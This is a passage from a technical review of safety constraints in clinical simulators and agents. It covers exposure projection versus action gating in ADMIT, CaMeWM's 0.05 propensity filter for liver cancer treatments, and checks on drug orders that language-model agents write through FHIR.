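The more serious flaw is that projection leaves the dosing plan unchanged. In the illustration with doses of 1, the fifth dose takes exposure to 3.23 and projection resets it to 3. The sixth takes it to 3.34 and projection resets it again. In a real patient on this plan, nothing removes the extra drug, so exposure reaches 3.52 after the sixth dose. The simulator therefore shows a patient who received every dose without passing the limit, which is impossible.

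*DDAT* (2025), a method for planning robot movements, applies a stricter standard to simulated paths. It projects a path so that the robot can reach each state from the one before. Under the exposure rule, a patient at 2.86 who gets a dose of 1 moves to 3.23, so a next state of 3 would fail this standard.

This flaw is dangerous when a planner uses the simulator. The planning formula in the first section rejects a treatment sequence if too many simulated patients exceed a limit on harm. With perfect projection, no simulated patient exceeds a limit on exposure, so that limit would not rule out any plan, even a tenfold overdose. If the simulated tumour still responds to the full doses, the planner will even rank the overdose above lower doses.

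Projection makes more sense for impossible states. SepsisAgent's simulated patient had a negative liver enzyme level, and moving that value to zero would correct the simulator's mistake. But a patient can exceed a toxicity limit, which Han and colleagues describe as a threshold that investigators choose, not a physical impossibility. If the simulator predicts that a plan will exceed the limit, the doctor needs to see that prediction.

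Even for impossible states, the method of correction affects the results. Trupin and Xue (2026), in *Enforcing Constraints in Generative Sampling via Adaptive Correction Scheduling*, show that projecting only once, at the end, can give results that are "feasible but wrong", because the model has by then calculated many steps from impossible states. ADMIT avoids this by correcting each block before it continues. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) describes how crude projection can also pull samples towards the nearest permitted points instead of spreading them realistically. With an exposure limit of 3, very different patients could all end up at almost exactly 3.

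### The action gate

An action gate for exposure checks each dose before the model simulates it, so the simulated patient has the exposure that her doses produce.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use a correction that looks almost the same as ADMIT's projection but acts on the action. For a single drug it is

$$a^{*} = a - \frac{[\,c + g a - C_{\max}]_+}{g^2}\, g$$

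where $a$ is the proposed dose, $c$ is the exposure left over from earlier doses, and $g$ is how much each unit of dose adds. Before the fifth dose in the illustration, the leftover exposure is 0.78 × 2.86 = 2.23 and $g$ is 1. A full dose would exceed the limit by 0.23, so the gate allows 0.77. The table compares both methods, assuming that each works perfectly.

| Dose number | Exposure the full plan causes | Exposure shown after projection | Dose the gate allows | Exposure with the gate |
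|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 3.23 | 3.00 | 0.77 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 3.52 | 3.00 | 0.66 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 0.66 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 3.92 | 3.00 | 0.66 | 3.00 |

Both methods show an exposure of 3, but only the gate gives a plan that would produce that exposure if a doctor followed it. In simulated control tasks, Dalal and colleagues found that their correction kept a learning program within its limits throughout training, while penalties in the reward did not. They restrict the method to physical systems in which an action takes effect quickly. Drug exposure meets that condition because it rises as soon as the patient gets the dose, but many of the harms it causes take longer to appear.

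The gate's designers have to decide whether to drop or trim a dose that is too large. Han and colleagues write that their gate "suppresses" such doses. If it drops them completely, the patient in the illustration misses the fifth, seventh and ninth doses and gets 7 units over ten steps, compared with about 8.1 if it trims them. The two schedules could affect the tumour differently, so the simulator has to report which doses it actually simulated. As Han and colleagues put it, the gate defines a modified policy. Like an insulin pump, the gate also can't remove drug that is already in the body, such as from a dose at another hospital.

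*ALPACA* (2026), which simulates medication for Alzheimer's disease, ends the run with a reward of zero if any predicted measurement is more than three standard deviations from its average in the training data. This makes it harder for a policy to gain reward from the simulator's errors. However, the bounds are based on what is common in the data, so they don't exclude states that are common but harmful.

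### The limit experiment

Han and colleagues tested state projection on 512 simulated patients, with an exposure limit of 3, three rounds of correction and a plan to always treat. The share of generated states that broke the limit fell from 89.6% to 1.0% in one setting and from 92.8% to 27.7% in the other. They ran the experiment once and report no test of the action gate.

The two settings differ in treatment persistence, which was 0.9 in the first and zero in the second. Han and colleagues don't explain why it matters so much. In their dosing experiment, a value of 0.9 makes each dose in the training data resemble the one before. If persistence means the same here, long runs of treatment were rarer in the data for the second setting, and the model may have been less reliable on a plan that never stops treating.

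The drop to 1.0% is less reassuring than it looks, because projection did not change the doses. If each treatment counts as a dose of 1, as in the illustration, a patient on this plan passes the limit at the fifth dose and stays above it for as long as treatment continues. In that case, the 89.6% before projection describes the plan better than the 1.0% after it. Exposure follows from the doses and $\lambda$, so a short calculation would flag the plan before the simulation starts, without a diffusion model.

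The violation rate also counts an exposure of 3.01 the same as one of 4.5. The experiment did not measure how projection changed the predicted effect on the tumour.

### Three schedules with the same total dose

A separate experiment used exposure as an input, with no limit on it. Its tumour simulator is based on the lung-cancer model in *Prediction of Treatment Response for Combined Chemo- and Radiation Therapy* (Geng, Paganetti and Grassberger, 2017). In that model, growth slows as the tumour gets larger, and chemotherapy kills a proportion of the cancer cells. Geng and colleagues built it to predict survival curves for groups of patients in clinical trials. ADMIT had to predict the simulator's output, so the "true" effects below come from the simulator.

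Each simulated patient had 12 observed steps followed by 12 forecast steps. Han and colleagues trained ADMIT on 1,000 patients and tested it on 300, repeating the training three times. They compared three schedules with a total dose of 4.8. The last column applies the exposure rule to a patient who starts with no drug in the body.

| Schedule | Doses over 12 steps | Exposure after the last dose |
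|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.4 throughout | 1.73 |
| Front-loaded | 0.6 for four steps, then 0.3 | 1.41 |
| Break | 0.5 for four steps, 0.2 for four, then 0.5 | 1.84 |

A cap on the total dose doesn't distinguish between these schedules, but the tumour responds to them differently. ADMIT predicted most of the difference. Its typical error for front-loaded against steady dosing was 0.102, compared with 0.465 for a reference with no timing effect. For the break schedule, its error was 0.064, compared with 0.207 for the reference.

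Adding the exposure input cut the error for the break schedule from 0.081 to between 0.061 and 0.064, and it helped about as much even when $\lambda$ was wrong. Han and colleagues suggest that the model was already computing the exposure from the doses. In a model without the extra input, a simple readout of the internal summary did recover 96% of the variation in exposure. This tolerance for a wrong $\lambda$ applies only to the input. An action gate that used $\lambda$ = 0.60 when the true value was 0.78 would calculate a long-run exposure of 2.5 for doses of 1 and allow them all, while the true exposure rose to 4.5.

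The exposure input also had a cost. Han and colleagues compared a constant dose of 0.6 with one of 0.2 and divided the predicted difference in tumour volume by the true one:

| Exposure input | Error in tumour volume | Predicted dose effect, as a share of the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 96% |
| 60% retained per step | 0.56 | 89% |
| 78% retained (correct) | 0.50 | 84% |
| 90% retained | 0.48 | 80% |

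The better a version forecast tumour volume, the more it underestimated the benefit of a higher dose. This pattern held in all three training runs, though the experiment doesn't show why. A model can forecast well and still misjudge a treatment effect because the effect is the difference between two forecasts. A model that overestimates every tumour by 2 units under both doses forecasts badly but gets the effect exactly right, while a model with small errors in both forecasts can still underestimate the difference between them. If the higher dose actually shrinks a tumour by 10 units, the best forecaster in the table predicts 8. A planner that weighs this benefit against side effects could choose too low a dose.

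Han and colleagues also trained a simpler recurrent network that predicts a single course. It forecast tumour volume better than ADMIT (an error of 0.42 against 0.50 with the correct exposure input) and recovered a similar share (85%) of the dose effect. They trained it for five times as many passes through the data as ADMIT, so the comparison isn't entirely even. Still, the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer diffusion for average predictions. Diffusion's potential advantage is that it generates a range of possible courses, but nobody has yet checked whether that range matches the real uncertainty.

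### Compliance, treatment effects and safety

A simulator can stay within a limit and still be wrong about what the drug does. In the extreme case, its predictions don't depend on the dose. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) trained 81 models to predict the course of sepsis and found that their errors barely changed when the researchers set every dose to zero or shuffled the doses. Such a model could keep every predicted value in a safe range under any plan, because the plan hardly affects its predictions.

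*Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (Xu, Konz and colleagues, 2026) therefore constrains the effect of a drug instead of the patient's state. Its intensive-care simulator, PhysioWorld, makes each prediction twice, once with the recorded doses and once without. The difference is the drugs' predicted effect. The simulator removes any part of that effect whose direction contradicts one of 70 pharmacological rules, for example a drop in blood pressure from a vasopressor. When the researchers deleted doses from the input, predictions moved in the right direction 86% of the time, compared with 46% for the same model without the rules.

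Like the training term that Zhang and colleagues tried, these rules cover only the direction of an effect. When Xu and colleagues also added a range for each effect's size, estimated from patient records, they lost most of the improvement in accuracy. Doctors tend to give sicker patients more drug, which distorts estimates of an effect's size as well as its direction. Researchers therefore need a simulator with known answers, as in the tumour experiment, or a randomized trial to check a size.

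Correct average effects still don't show which patients a treatment would harm. Suppose half of all patients do badly on drug A and half do badly on drug B. Switching from B to A harms nobody if these are the same patients, but it harms everyone who does badly on A if they are different patients. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) constructs a case in which two simulators make identical predictions for each treatment, yet switching harms no one in the first and a third of all patients in the second. Data on outcomes under each treatment can't show which simulator is right, because each patient receives only one treatment at a time.

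Han and colleagues run ADMIT with the same random noise for a patient under every schedule, which reduced the sampling error in the break comparison from 0.119 to 0.005. This is sensible for comparing averages, but using the paired courses to count patients harmed by the break schedule would assume that equal noise means the same patient. Han and colleagues acknowledge that individual comparisons of this kind need extra assumptions.

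Clinical safety also depends on whether the limit is correct. The value of 3 is in the simulator's own units and has no link to toxicity in people. A hospital would need evidence of the exposure at which a particular drug starts to cause harm, and an estimate of how quickly each patient clears it. Fan and colleagues make the general point that a model with built-in pharmacology depends on that pharmacology's assumptions, which researchers have to validate separately.

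Han and colleagues say that meeting the limit doesn't certify clinical safety, and they list many gaps in their evidence. The dosing experiment did not test patients with different clearance rates, an incorrect exposure equation, unfamiliar schedules or plans that adapt to the patient. Its doses did not depend on tumour volume, so it avoided the confounding that distorts hospital records. In training, ADMIT received a noise-free version of the tumour signal, which is not available in hospitals. In most of the other experiments, the encoder read the patient's entire record, including measurements from the period it was supposed to predict.

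The experiments with real intensive-care records are even further from testing a limit. In one, Han and colleagues added simulated outcomes to the records of 11,308 stays and left out both the exposure calculation and the limit. In another, they used ADMIT to compare no treatment with 20 hours of norepinephrine at 0.5 µg/kg/min and fluid at 500 mL per hour. The predicted difference in lactate was 0.067 on a normalised scale, compared with a typical forecasting error of 1.17. Han and colleagues call these doses illustrative and caution that the small difference doesn't show that the treatments have little effect. The fluid alone totals 10 litres, so even a loose cumulative limit in an action gate would have stopped the plan before ADMIT simulated it.

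## CaMeWM and treatments with enough past data

ADMIT limits how much drug a simulated patient may carry. CaMeWM, a liver cancer simulator published in October 2026, limits which treatments it simulates, based on how often doctors gave them to similar patients. The treatments are versions of transarterial chemoembolization (TACE), in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the artery that feeds the tumour, injects chemotherapy and blocks the artery with oil or small particles. The blockage holds the drug in place and cuts off the tumour's blood supply.

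### How MeWM defines its options

CaMeWM builds on an earlier system, MeWM. *Medical World Model* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how MeWM starts with a list of chemotherapy drugs and a list of blocking materials, both based on TACE guidelines. A language model, GPT-4o, picks candidates from the lists based on the patient's CT scan, and another, DeepSeek-R1, narrows them down using clinical rules. For example, a protocol can't combine two platinum drugs, such as cisplatin and oxaliplatin, because their toxicity adds up. MeWM also caps the number of drugs and materials in a protocol.

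MeWM then builds the protocol one item at a time. For each candidate drug, a diffusion model generates several CT scans showing how the tumour might look afterwards, and a survival model scores the risk in each. MeWM adds the drug with the lowest average risk, and later chooses the blocking materials in the same way.

These limits are not guaranteed to apply, because a language model supplies the clinical rules for each patient. The platinum rule, for example, applies only if the model produces it that time. A fixed table of forbidden combinations would be easier for a pharmacist to check.

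The search also adds drugs by name, without checking the dose. Doses appear in the text that describes past procedures to the simulator, but not reliably. One published example lists 100 mL of oxaliplatin, while records in the appendix of *Medical World Model* list 100 mg. Oxaliplatin concentrate usually contains 5 mg per millilitre, so 100 mL would contain 500 mg. The volume in the report may refer to a diluted solution, but the text passed to the simulator doesn't make that clear.

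Yang and colleagues scored protocols by how closely they matched the drugs and materials that doctors had actually used, with 100 for a perfect match. On their own hospital data, MeWM scored 52.4, and doctors who saw only the scan scored 48.8. With MeWM's suggestion, the doctors scored 61.5. On a public dataset, MeWM scored 64.1, and the doctors scored 71.4 without its help and 80.0 with it. The test sets were small, at roughly 34 and 16 cases. Matching past practice doesn't show that a patient would live longer, and a protocol better than the one doctors used would lose points for being different.

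In *CaMeWM*, Gao, He and colleagues (2026) point out that a simulated scan can look real even when the predicted treatment effect is wrong. Three radiologists each mistook between five and seven of 24 simulated scans for real ones. The predicted effect can be wrong because sicker patients tend to get different treatments, as in sepsis, which can mislead a simulator trained on the records.

### The 0.05 rule

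Before CaMeWM simulates a treatment, it estimates

$$e_a(h) = P(A = a \mid H = h)$$

CaMeWM simulates treatment $a$ for a patient with history $h$ only if the treatment's propensity score is at least 0.05. This score is the probability that a patient with that history would have received the treatment under the doctors' past practice, and a neural network learns it from their past choices. The history consists of the CT scan before treatment, an outline of the tumour, and eight clinical facts such as age, liver function and cancer stage.

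For each permitted treatment, CaMeWM generates eight follow-up scans and predicts survival from each. It averages the eight predictions, subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement among them, and recommends the treatment with the highest result.

Suppose 1,000 past patients resembled the current one, and 960 received treatment B while 40 received treatment A. The simulator has only 40 outcomes to learn from about A, and those patients may be unusual. If doctors chose A mainly for people too frail for B, many of them will have died early, and the simulator may overestimate the risk of A. If none of the 1,000 had received A, the simulator would have to extrapolate entirely from other patients and treatments.

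Treatment A has a probability of 0.04 here, so CaMeWM doesn't simulate it. That leaves only treatment B, at 0.96, which CaMeWM will recommend whether it predicts 105 weeks of survival or 60. A doctor who sees the recommendation needs to know that CaMeWM chose B because the filter excluded A. If the probabilities were 0.06 and 0.94, CaMeWM would simulate both treatments and could recommend A.

The estimate is too rough to distinguish 0.04 from 0.06. In CaMeWM's test, each network learned from about 50 patients. Even if all 50 closely resembled the current patient, an estimate of a true 5% share would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

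A share also doesn't show how many patients it is based on. A treatment given to 4% of 100,000 similar patients has 4,000 examples but fails the rule, while one given to 6% of 50 similar patients has three and passes. Requiring a minimum number of similar patients would address the lack of data more directly, but it would not solve the problem of unusual patients.

Whether a treatment passes also depends on how finely designers divide the options. CaMeWM treats a whole drug combination as one option, with no dose or timing. If 30% of similar patients received a combination, it passes. If that combination were split into ten equally common dose levels, each would have 3% and fail. In the sepsis grid, 25 equally common options would have 4% each, so all of them would fail. Broad labels have the opposite problem, because a tenfold overdose has the same label as the normal dose and so passes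 too. Without doses, CaMeWM also can't apply an exposure limit like ADMIT's.

### The test on 79 patients

Gao and colleagues used a public dataset of 105 patients from a cancer centre in Texas. They kept 79 episodes, one per patient, covering two permitted regimens. Fifty patients had received cisplatin, doxorubicin and mitomycin, and 29 had received doxorubicin loaded onto tiny beads. For each patient, the recommendation came from models trained on other patients.

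The outcome was restricted mean survival time, the average time patients stay alive up to a cut-off, here 36 months (156.4 weeks). If three patients live for 50, 100 and 200 weeks, the last counts as 156.4 and the average is about 102 weeks. The actual figure for the 79 patients was 103.62 weeks. Gao and colleagues estimate that CaMeWM's recommendations would have raised it to 113.22 weeks, a gain of 9.60 weeks, with a 95% interval from 0.61 weeks (about four days) to 18.13 weeks.

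Nobody treated these patients according to CaMeWM, so the gain is an off-policy estimate, like those for sepsis. For each patient $i$, it combines a prediction with a correction:

$$\hat{v}_i = \hat{Q}_i(\pi_i) + \frac{\mathbf{1}(A_i = \pi_i)}{\hat{e}_i}\,\big(Y_i - \hat{Q}_i(A_i)\big)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the recommended regimen, $A_i$ is the regimen the patient received, and $\hat{e}_i$ is the estimated probability of the received regimen. $Y_i$ is the patient's survival, adjusted for people whose follow-up ended early. $\hat{Q}_i$ is a survival prediction from a separate statistical model that doesn't use the simulated scans. The correction applies only if the patient received the recommended regimen. Suppose the model predicts that a patient would live 110 weeks on that regimen. If she had a 50% chance of receiving it, did receive it, and lived 120 weeks, her value is 110 + 10/0.5 = 130.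 If she received the other regimen, her value is 110.

About 40 of the 79 patients had received the recommended regimen. For the rest, the estimate uses a predicted outcome because they never received that regimen.

The calculation assumes that the recorded history includes everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's survival. The year of treatment, for instance, isn't among the eight clinical facts. If doctors adopted the beads later, and later patients also had better drugs to follow, the beads would look better than they are. The calculation also assumes that patients who dropped out of follow-up would have survived about as long as the rest. It can still work if either the treatment probabilities or the survival predictions are wrong, but not if both are. The survival model has a clear weakness because tumour diameter is missing for 41 of the 79 patients, and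 Gao and colleagues filled the gaps with a typical value.

The much simpler rule of recommending the beads for everyone might have done as well as CaMeWM. Two of the standard survival models in the comparison agreed with the doctors in 36.7% of cases (29 of 79), which, together with their other scores, implies that they followed this rule. Gao and colleagues don't report an estimated survival gain for it, so it is unclear whether CaMeWM's individual choices were better. The simulated scans didn't clearly improve survival prediction either. CaMeWM ranked patients by survival about as well as one of these standard models (0.615 against 0.609, where 0.5 is chance).

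### Why the test says little about the filter

Gao and colleagues report that CaMeWM never abstained from making a recommendation. It couldn't have abstained with only two regimens, because their probabilities add up to 1 and at least one is always 0.5 or higher. Every option could fall below the 0.05 threshold only if there were more than 20 of them.

The filter could still remove one of the two regimens, and it seems to have done so at least twice. For 77 of the 79 patients, both the recommended regimen and the one they had received met the threshold. Every recommended regimen had a probability of at least 0.363, so for the other two patients, the regimen they had received was the one below the threshold. The paper doesn't compare CaMeWM's recommendations with and without the filter, so it's unclear whether the filter prevented a bad choice in those two cases or blocked a good one.

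Gao and colleagues did most of the filtering before the test began. They excluded 19 of the 99 patients with complete records because those patients had received other regimens that were too rare. A system used in a hospital would get requests for such treatments. A proper test would include those patients, or use a simulated disease with known treatment effects, and count how many harmful recommendations the filter stops and how many good ones it blocks. Gao and colleagues also ran simulations in which one treatment became rare, but these tested the statistical estimates, not the tumour simulator.

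The filter also fails to detect when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. If nobody in that data had a liver transplant, the network will still give a transplant patient's two possible regimens probabilities that add up to 100%, and at least one regimen will pass the filter.

### Common but harmful, safe but new

A treatment can be common because doctors keep making the same mistake. *Contraindicated medication use in dialysis patients undergoing percutaneous coronary intervention* covers 22,778 people on dialysis who had a procedure to open a narrowed heart artery at 829 US hospitals between 2004 and 2008. Two anti-clotting drugs, enoxaparin and eptifibatide, were contraindicated or not recommended for dialysis patients, yet 22.3% received at least one of them. Of those patients, 5.6% bled in hospital, compared with 2.9% of the rest. Among patients with similar chances of receiving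 the drugs, the odds of bleeding were still 63% higher for those who received them.

Based on these overall shares, a 0.05 rule would allow eptifibatide (14.3% of patients) and enoxaparin (10.4%) individually and exclude only the combination (2.4%). Some doctors may have knowingly accepted the risk, but the rule can't distinguish them from doctors who overlooked the warning.

The 0.05 rule can also exclude a safe dose because it is new. On 28 April 2020, the FDA approved a new schedule for the cancer drug pembrolizumab, 400 mg every six weeks, alongside the existing 200 mg every three weeks. The approval relied on models of how the body handles the drug, which compared the predicted exposure with exposure already observed in patients. Hospital records from before that day would contain hardly anyone on the new schedule, so the rule would exclude it. If doctors took the exclusion as medical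 advice and avoided the new schedule, the records would never include enough patients for the rule to allow it.

These cases are a strong objection to using past frequency as the only safety limit. The objection is weaker when past frequency is used alongside clinical rules, because the rules determine whether the patient may have the drug, and the past data are needed only to check whether the simulator has a basis for its prediction.

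| | Clinical rules allow it | Clinical rules forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in similar patients** | Simulate it | Block it, as with enoxaparin on dialysis |
| **Rare in similar patients** | Don't simulate it, and leave the decision to a doctor, as with pembrolizumab in 2020 | Block it |

The system should report whether it refused a treatment because there were too few similar patients to predict the effect or because the drug is contraindicated. In the first case a doctor can still prescribe the drug on other evidence, but in the second someone with the authority must first make an exception.

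Clinical rules can be wrong too. *Prescription of off-label medications in patients on dialysis* (Touzot, Amato and colleagues, 2025) reviews drugs whose labels once excluded these patients, often because the original trials had left them out. Doctors prescribed one of these drugs, the hepatitis C treatment sofosbuvir, anyway, and a later analysis of 20 studies with 514 dialysis patients found it safe and effective. A drug that is common in the records but forbidden by the rules is therefore worth reporting to whoever maintains the rules, while the block stays in place.

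### Staying close to the data in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy only on past records, has the same difficulty with rare treatments. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method, lowers the estimated value of treatments that are missing from the data. This discourages the policy from choosing those treatments but, unlike CaMeWM's hard threshold, doesn't rule them out.

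*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that penalising unfamiliar treatments isn't enough when a policy makes many decisions, because a series of ordinary doses can still lead to a patient state that the records don't contain. Its check therefore covers the patient's state and the treatment together, which would also help with the transplant patient. The method also requires oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. These clinical limits apply to averages over many simulated patients, so individual patients can still fall below them.

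In the CaMeWM sepsis experiment, on 18,923 intensive-care stays, a planner with clinical limits but no data check chose doses that almost never matched the doctors'. Its score for changes in fluid dose from one step to the next was 76 times theirs. The planner satisfied the clinical limits, and the simulator predicted fewer dangerous oxygen and urine levels than under the doctors' care, but the simulator had no data on such doses. With the data check added, the planner's doses matched the doctors' 55% of the time, and its score for dose changes fell to their level. Its estimated death rate was 1.4%, compared with 6.3% under the doctors, but that estimate comes from past records and is as hard to believe as the other sepsis estimates.

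## Drug orders written by language-model agents

CaMeWM recommends a drug combination and leaves the dose to the doctor. A language-model agent that writes orders in a hospital's record system must also give the dose, unit, route and timing, because a nurse or pharmacist will act on the order. If the agent gives these details as numbers and codes, a program can check them first.

### How an agent places an order

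A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out some of that text as commands. The program gives the model a list of tools and their inputs. The model replies with a tool's name and input values, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model chooses its next step. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks based on real medical cases, gives agents 14 tools. Nine search a patient's record, four add to it, for example by entering a drug order or a referral, and one saves files.

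The search and ordering tools use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a data standard from the organisation HL7 that the major record systems support. FHIR's name for a drug order is "MedicationRequest", which HL7 Europe (2025) defines as a request for both the supply of a drug and the instructions for giving it. An order for paracetamol could contain these fields:

| Field | Value |
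|---|---|
| Drug | Code for paracetamol 500 mg tablets |
| Dose quantity | 1, with the unit code for grams |
| Route | Code for "by mouth" |
| Timing | Once per period of 4 hours |
| Maximum per period | 4 grams per day |

A program can calculate with these fields. Like the paracetamol order in the first section, this one adds up to 6 grams a day, which exceeds the maximum it lists. That maximum can't serve as the hard limit because the agent fills in the field and could enter 8 grams, so a checker needs its own table of limits.

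Free text makes the calculation harder. The main inputs Liu and colleagues list for their ordering tool are the patient, the drug's name, the dose and the frequency as text. A checker behind this tool would have to recognise "every 4 hours", "q4h" and "six times a day" as the same schedule.

Learned simulators often have no order format at all. Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EHRWorld*, trained language models to simulate hospital stays, using 110,513 real stays and about 17.5 million recorded events. For a blood test, the simulator predicts a result. For a drug, it predicts nothing at that step, which the paper writes as

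$$P_\theta(v = \varnothing) = 1$$

where $v$ is the immediate outcome and $\varnothing$ means "empty". The drug simply joins the patient's history, where it can influence later predictions. The paper describes no check on the dose at this point, so 10 grams of paracetamol would enter the history as easily as 1 gram.

EHRWorld forecasts well over whole simulated stays, where its largest version had a success rate of 71.6% on numeric values at a 25% error tolerance, compared with 67.4% for GPT-5.2. But the simulator received the treatments that doctors had given, and Mu and colleagues leave comparisons of alternative treatments to future work. It also received each patient's diagnoses from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of a stay, so its input may have included diagnoses that the doctors had yet to make. The dataset contains only treatments that staff carried out, so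 a model trained on it learns nothing from the overdoses that pharmacists stopped.

### A small order checker

A checker between the agent and the record system or simulator can be quite simple. The invented example below accepts an order, refuses it, or refers it to a doctor or pharmacist. The patient is a 70 kg woman in pain after an operation, and the agent has ordered 1 gram of paracetamol by mouth every four hours.

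The checker first looks up the drug code in the hospital's list, confirms that the list allows grams for that drug, and converts the dose to 1,000 mg. It would refuse an unknown code or a dose of "1" with no unit. A permitted unit can still be the wrong one, as in the UCSF overdose, so the checker next compares the dose with the adult maximum for a single dose. That maximum is 1,000 mg, so the order passes.

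The checker next compares the order's daily total of 6,000 mg with the limit of 4,000 mg, refuses the order and gives the reason. The agent changes the interval to six hours. The new order's four daily doses total exactly 4,000 mg, so it passes this check.

The total has to cover any 24-hour period, not a calendar day. Suppose a nurse gives 1 gram at 8 a.m., noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. on Monday, then at midnight, 4 a.m., 8 a.m. and noon on Tuesday. The patient gets 4 grams each calendar day but 6 grams in the 24 hours starting at 8 a.m. on Monday.

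The patient may also be taking paracetamol under another name. Co-codamol tablets combine codeine, an opioid painkiller, with paracetamol, usually 500 mg per tablet. If she already takes two tablets every six hours, a checker that compares drug names will find no overlap with the new order. It has to split each product into its ingredients and add up each ingredient across all her drugs:

$$T = \sum_j m_j\, n_j$$

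Here $m_j$ is the amount of paracetamol in one dose of drug $j$, and $n_j$ is the number of doses in 24 hours.

| Order | Paracetamol per dose | Doses in 24 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol, 1 g every six hours | 1,000 mg | 4 | 4,000 mg |
| Co-codamol, two tablets every six hours | 1,000 mg | 4 | 4,000 mg |
| Both | | | 8,000 mg |

Each order alone is within the limit, but together they come to twice the limit. The checker should block the new order and refer the case, because someone has to decide whether she still needs the codeine. If the co-codamol order were "as needed", the checker would count the most she could take under it.

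After calculating the total, the checker compares each ingredient with her other drugs. Several days of regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect, so if she takes warfarin, the checker would refer the order and suggest a clotting test. It then looks for contraindications and reasons to lower the dose, such as severe liver disease or a very low body weight.

The strictest result from any check applies to the order. A single "refuse" blocks it, even if every other check returns "accept", and a single "refer" is enough to bring in a person. The checker must also fail safely. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for supervising clinical agents, authorises no change to a record if it can't verify which version of the rules it is using or can't write to its log. This prevents unchecked orders, but a missed dose can also harm a patient, so a failure must also trigger an alert to staff.

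### When the allergy field is empty

Suppose the agent orders amoxicillin, a penicillin, and a search for the patient's allergies returns nothing. She may have no allergies, but it may also be that nobody asked her, that the allergy is in a letter from another hospital, or that the search failed. FHIR lets staff record "no known allergies", so a checker can distinguish that answer from an empty record. A checker that only looks for a match between drug and allergy will treat the order as safe in both cases.

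An allergy may also be recorded somewhere the agent doesn't search. None of the 14 tools in PhysicianBench is for allergy records. In an example that Liu and colleagues publish, the patient's allergy to anti-inflammatory painkillers appears in her 47-entry list of medical conditions. Their software also cuts off search results after 10,000 characters. It warns the agent when it does this, but the agent could still miss an entry near the end.

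*Logit-Boundary Geometric Belief Interfaces and Sparse Sheaf-Enclave Protocols* (2026) proposes a design for exchanging health records in which the allergy check can return "unknown" as well as no conflict, possible conflict or confirmed conflict. Similarly, if local rules require a recent kidney test before metformin, a diabetes drug, and the record has none, the design sends the order to review.

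For the amoxicillin order, the checker should first search the notes and past prescriptions for evidence of whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. If it finds none, it should refer the order with a specific question for someone to ask her, such as "Have you ever reacted to penicillin?" Saving the answer prevents the same interruption next time. Refusing the order outright would be too strict, because if she has sepsis and can't speak, a delay in antibiotics may be more dangerous than the possible allergy. A doctor can accept that risk or choose an antibiotic from another family.

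A checker that stopped an order whenever any fact was missing would stop nearly every order, so the rules need to list which facts each drug requires and how recent they must be. For example, a missing kidney test matters for metformin but rarely for one dose of paracetamol.

Language models also overlook allergies that are on record. *RxEval* (2026) took 137 cases in which two Gemini models had chosen a drug on the patient's allergy list, and repeated the list at the end of the prompt. The models then avoided the listed drugs in 117 cases but still chose one in the other 20. In the 117 cases, they could evidently use the list but had missed it earlier in a long prompt. A lookup in code works wherever the list appears, but only if it can match an allergy entry to the drug.

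### What a valid order can still get wrong

A schema is a formal description of an order's fields and the values they can take. It can ensure that the dose is a number, the unit exists and the drug code is on the list, but not that the order suits the patient.

FHIR's general schema doesn't guarantee a complete order. The route is optional, as HL7 Czech's definitions show. In HL7's *dosage examples*, from a July 2026 draft of the standard, an order for iron sucrose has times and a number of doses but no amount. A second version gives the amount as "1 dose", which a program can't compare with a maximum in milligrams. A hospital that wants to check totals has to make these fields required and restrict the units.

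A complete and valid order can also contradict itself. An example in an earlier HL7 draft prescribed one 2.5 mg tablet a day of perindopril, a blood-pressure drug, in the text but gave the coded dose as 10 mg. Both values have the right form, but a checker could catch the mismatch by calculating the dose from the tablet's strength, or by turning the codes back into a sentence for the prescriber to read.

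Whether a drug suits a patient depends on patient data, much of which isn't stored in structured fields. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compares a rule-based prescription check with one that also uses a language model. In special populations, such as people with kidney disease or frail older people, the rule-based check found none of the true risks because the relevant facts were in notes and laboratory reports. The language-model system found most of them. But when it checked whether a drug matched the patient's illness, fewer than half of its warnings were right. For instance, it flagged saline used to flush a tube because the package insert doesn't list that use.

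These results suggest that a language model's output should be able to make the checker stricter but not more lenient. If the model finds "stage 4 kidney disease" in a note, the checker can refer an order that passes its rules. An order that fails the rules should stay refused, even if the model's output is reassuring.

### Tests of agents that place orders

*MedAgentBench* (2025) was the first widely used test of agents in a simulated record system. It has 300 tasks and the records of 100 patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored 69.67%, the best of the original scores that Stanford HAI lists. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a second version of the agent software, which added calculation tools and a memory that stores instructions after each failure. This version scored 91% with GPT-4.1.

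That score is a poor measure of how well an agent prescribes. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports that only three of the original 300 MedAgentBench tasks require a drug order, so an agent could get all three wrong and still score 99%. The benchmark also never carries out an order. It checks that the order is readable data and returns a success message to the agent.

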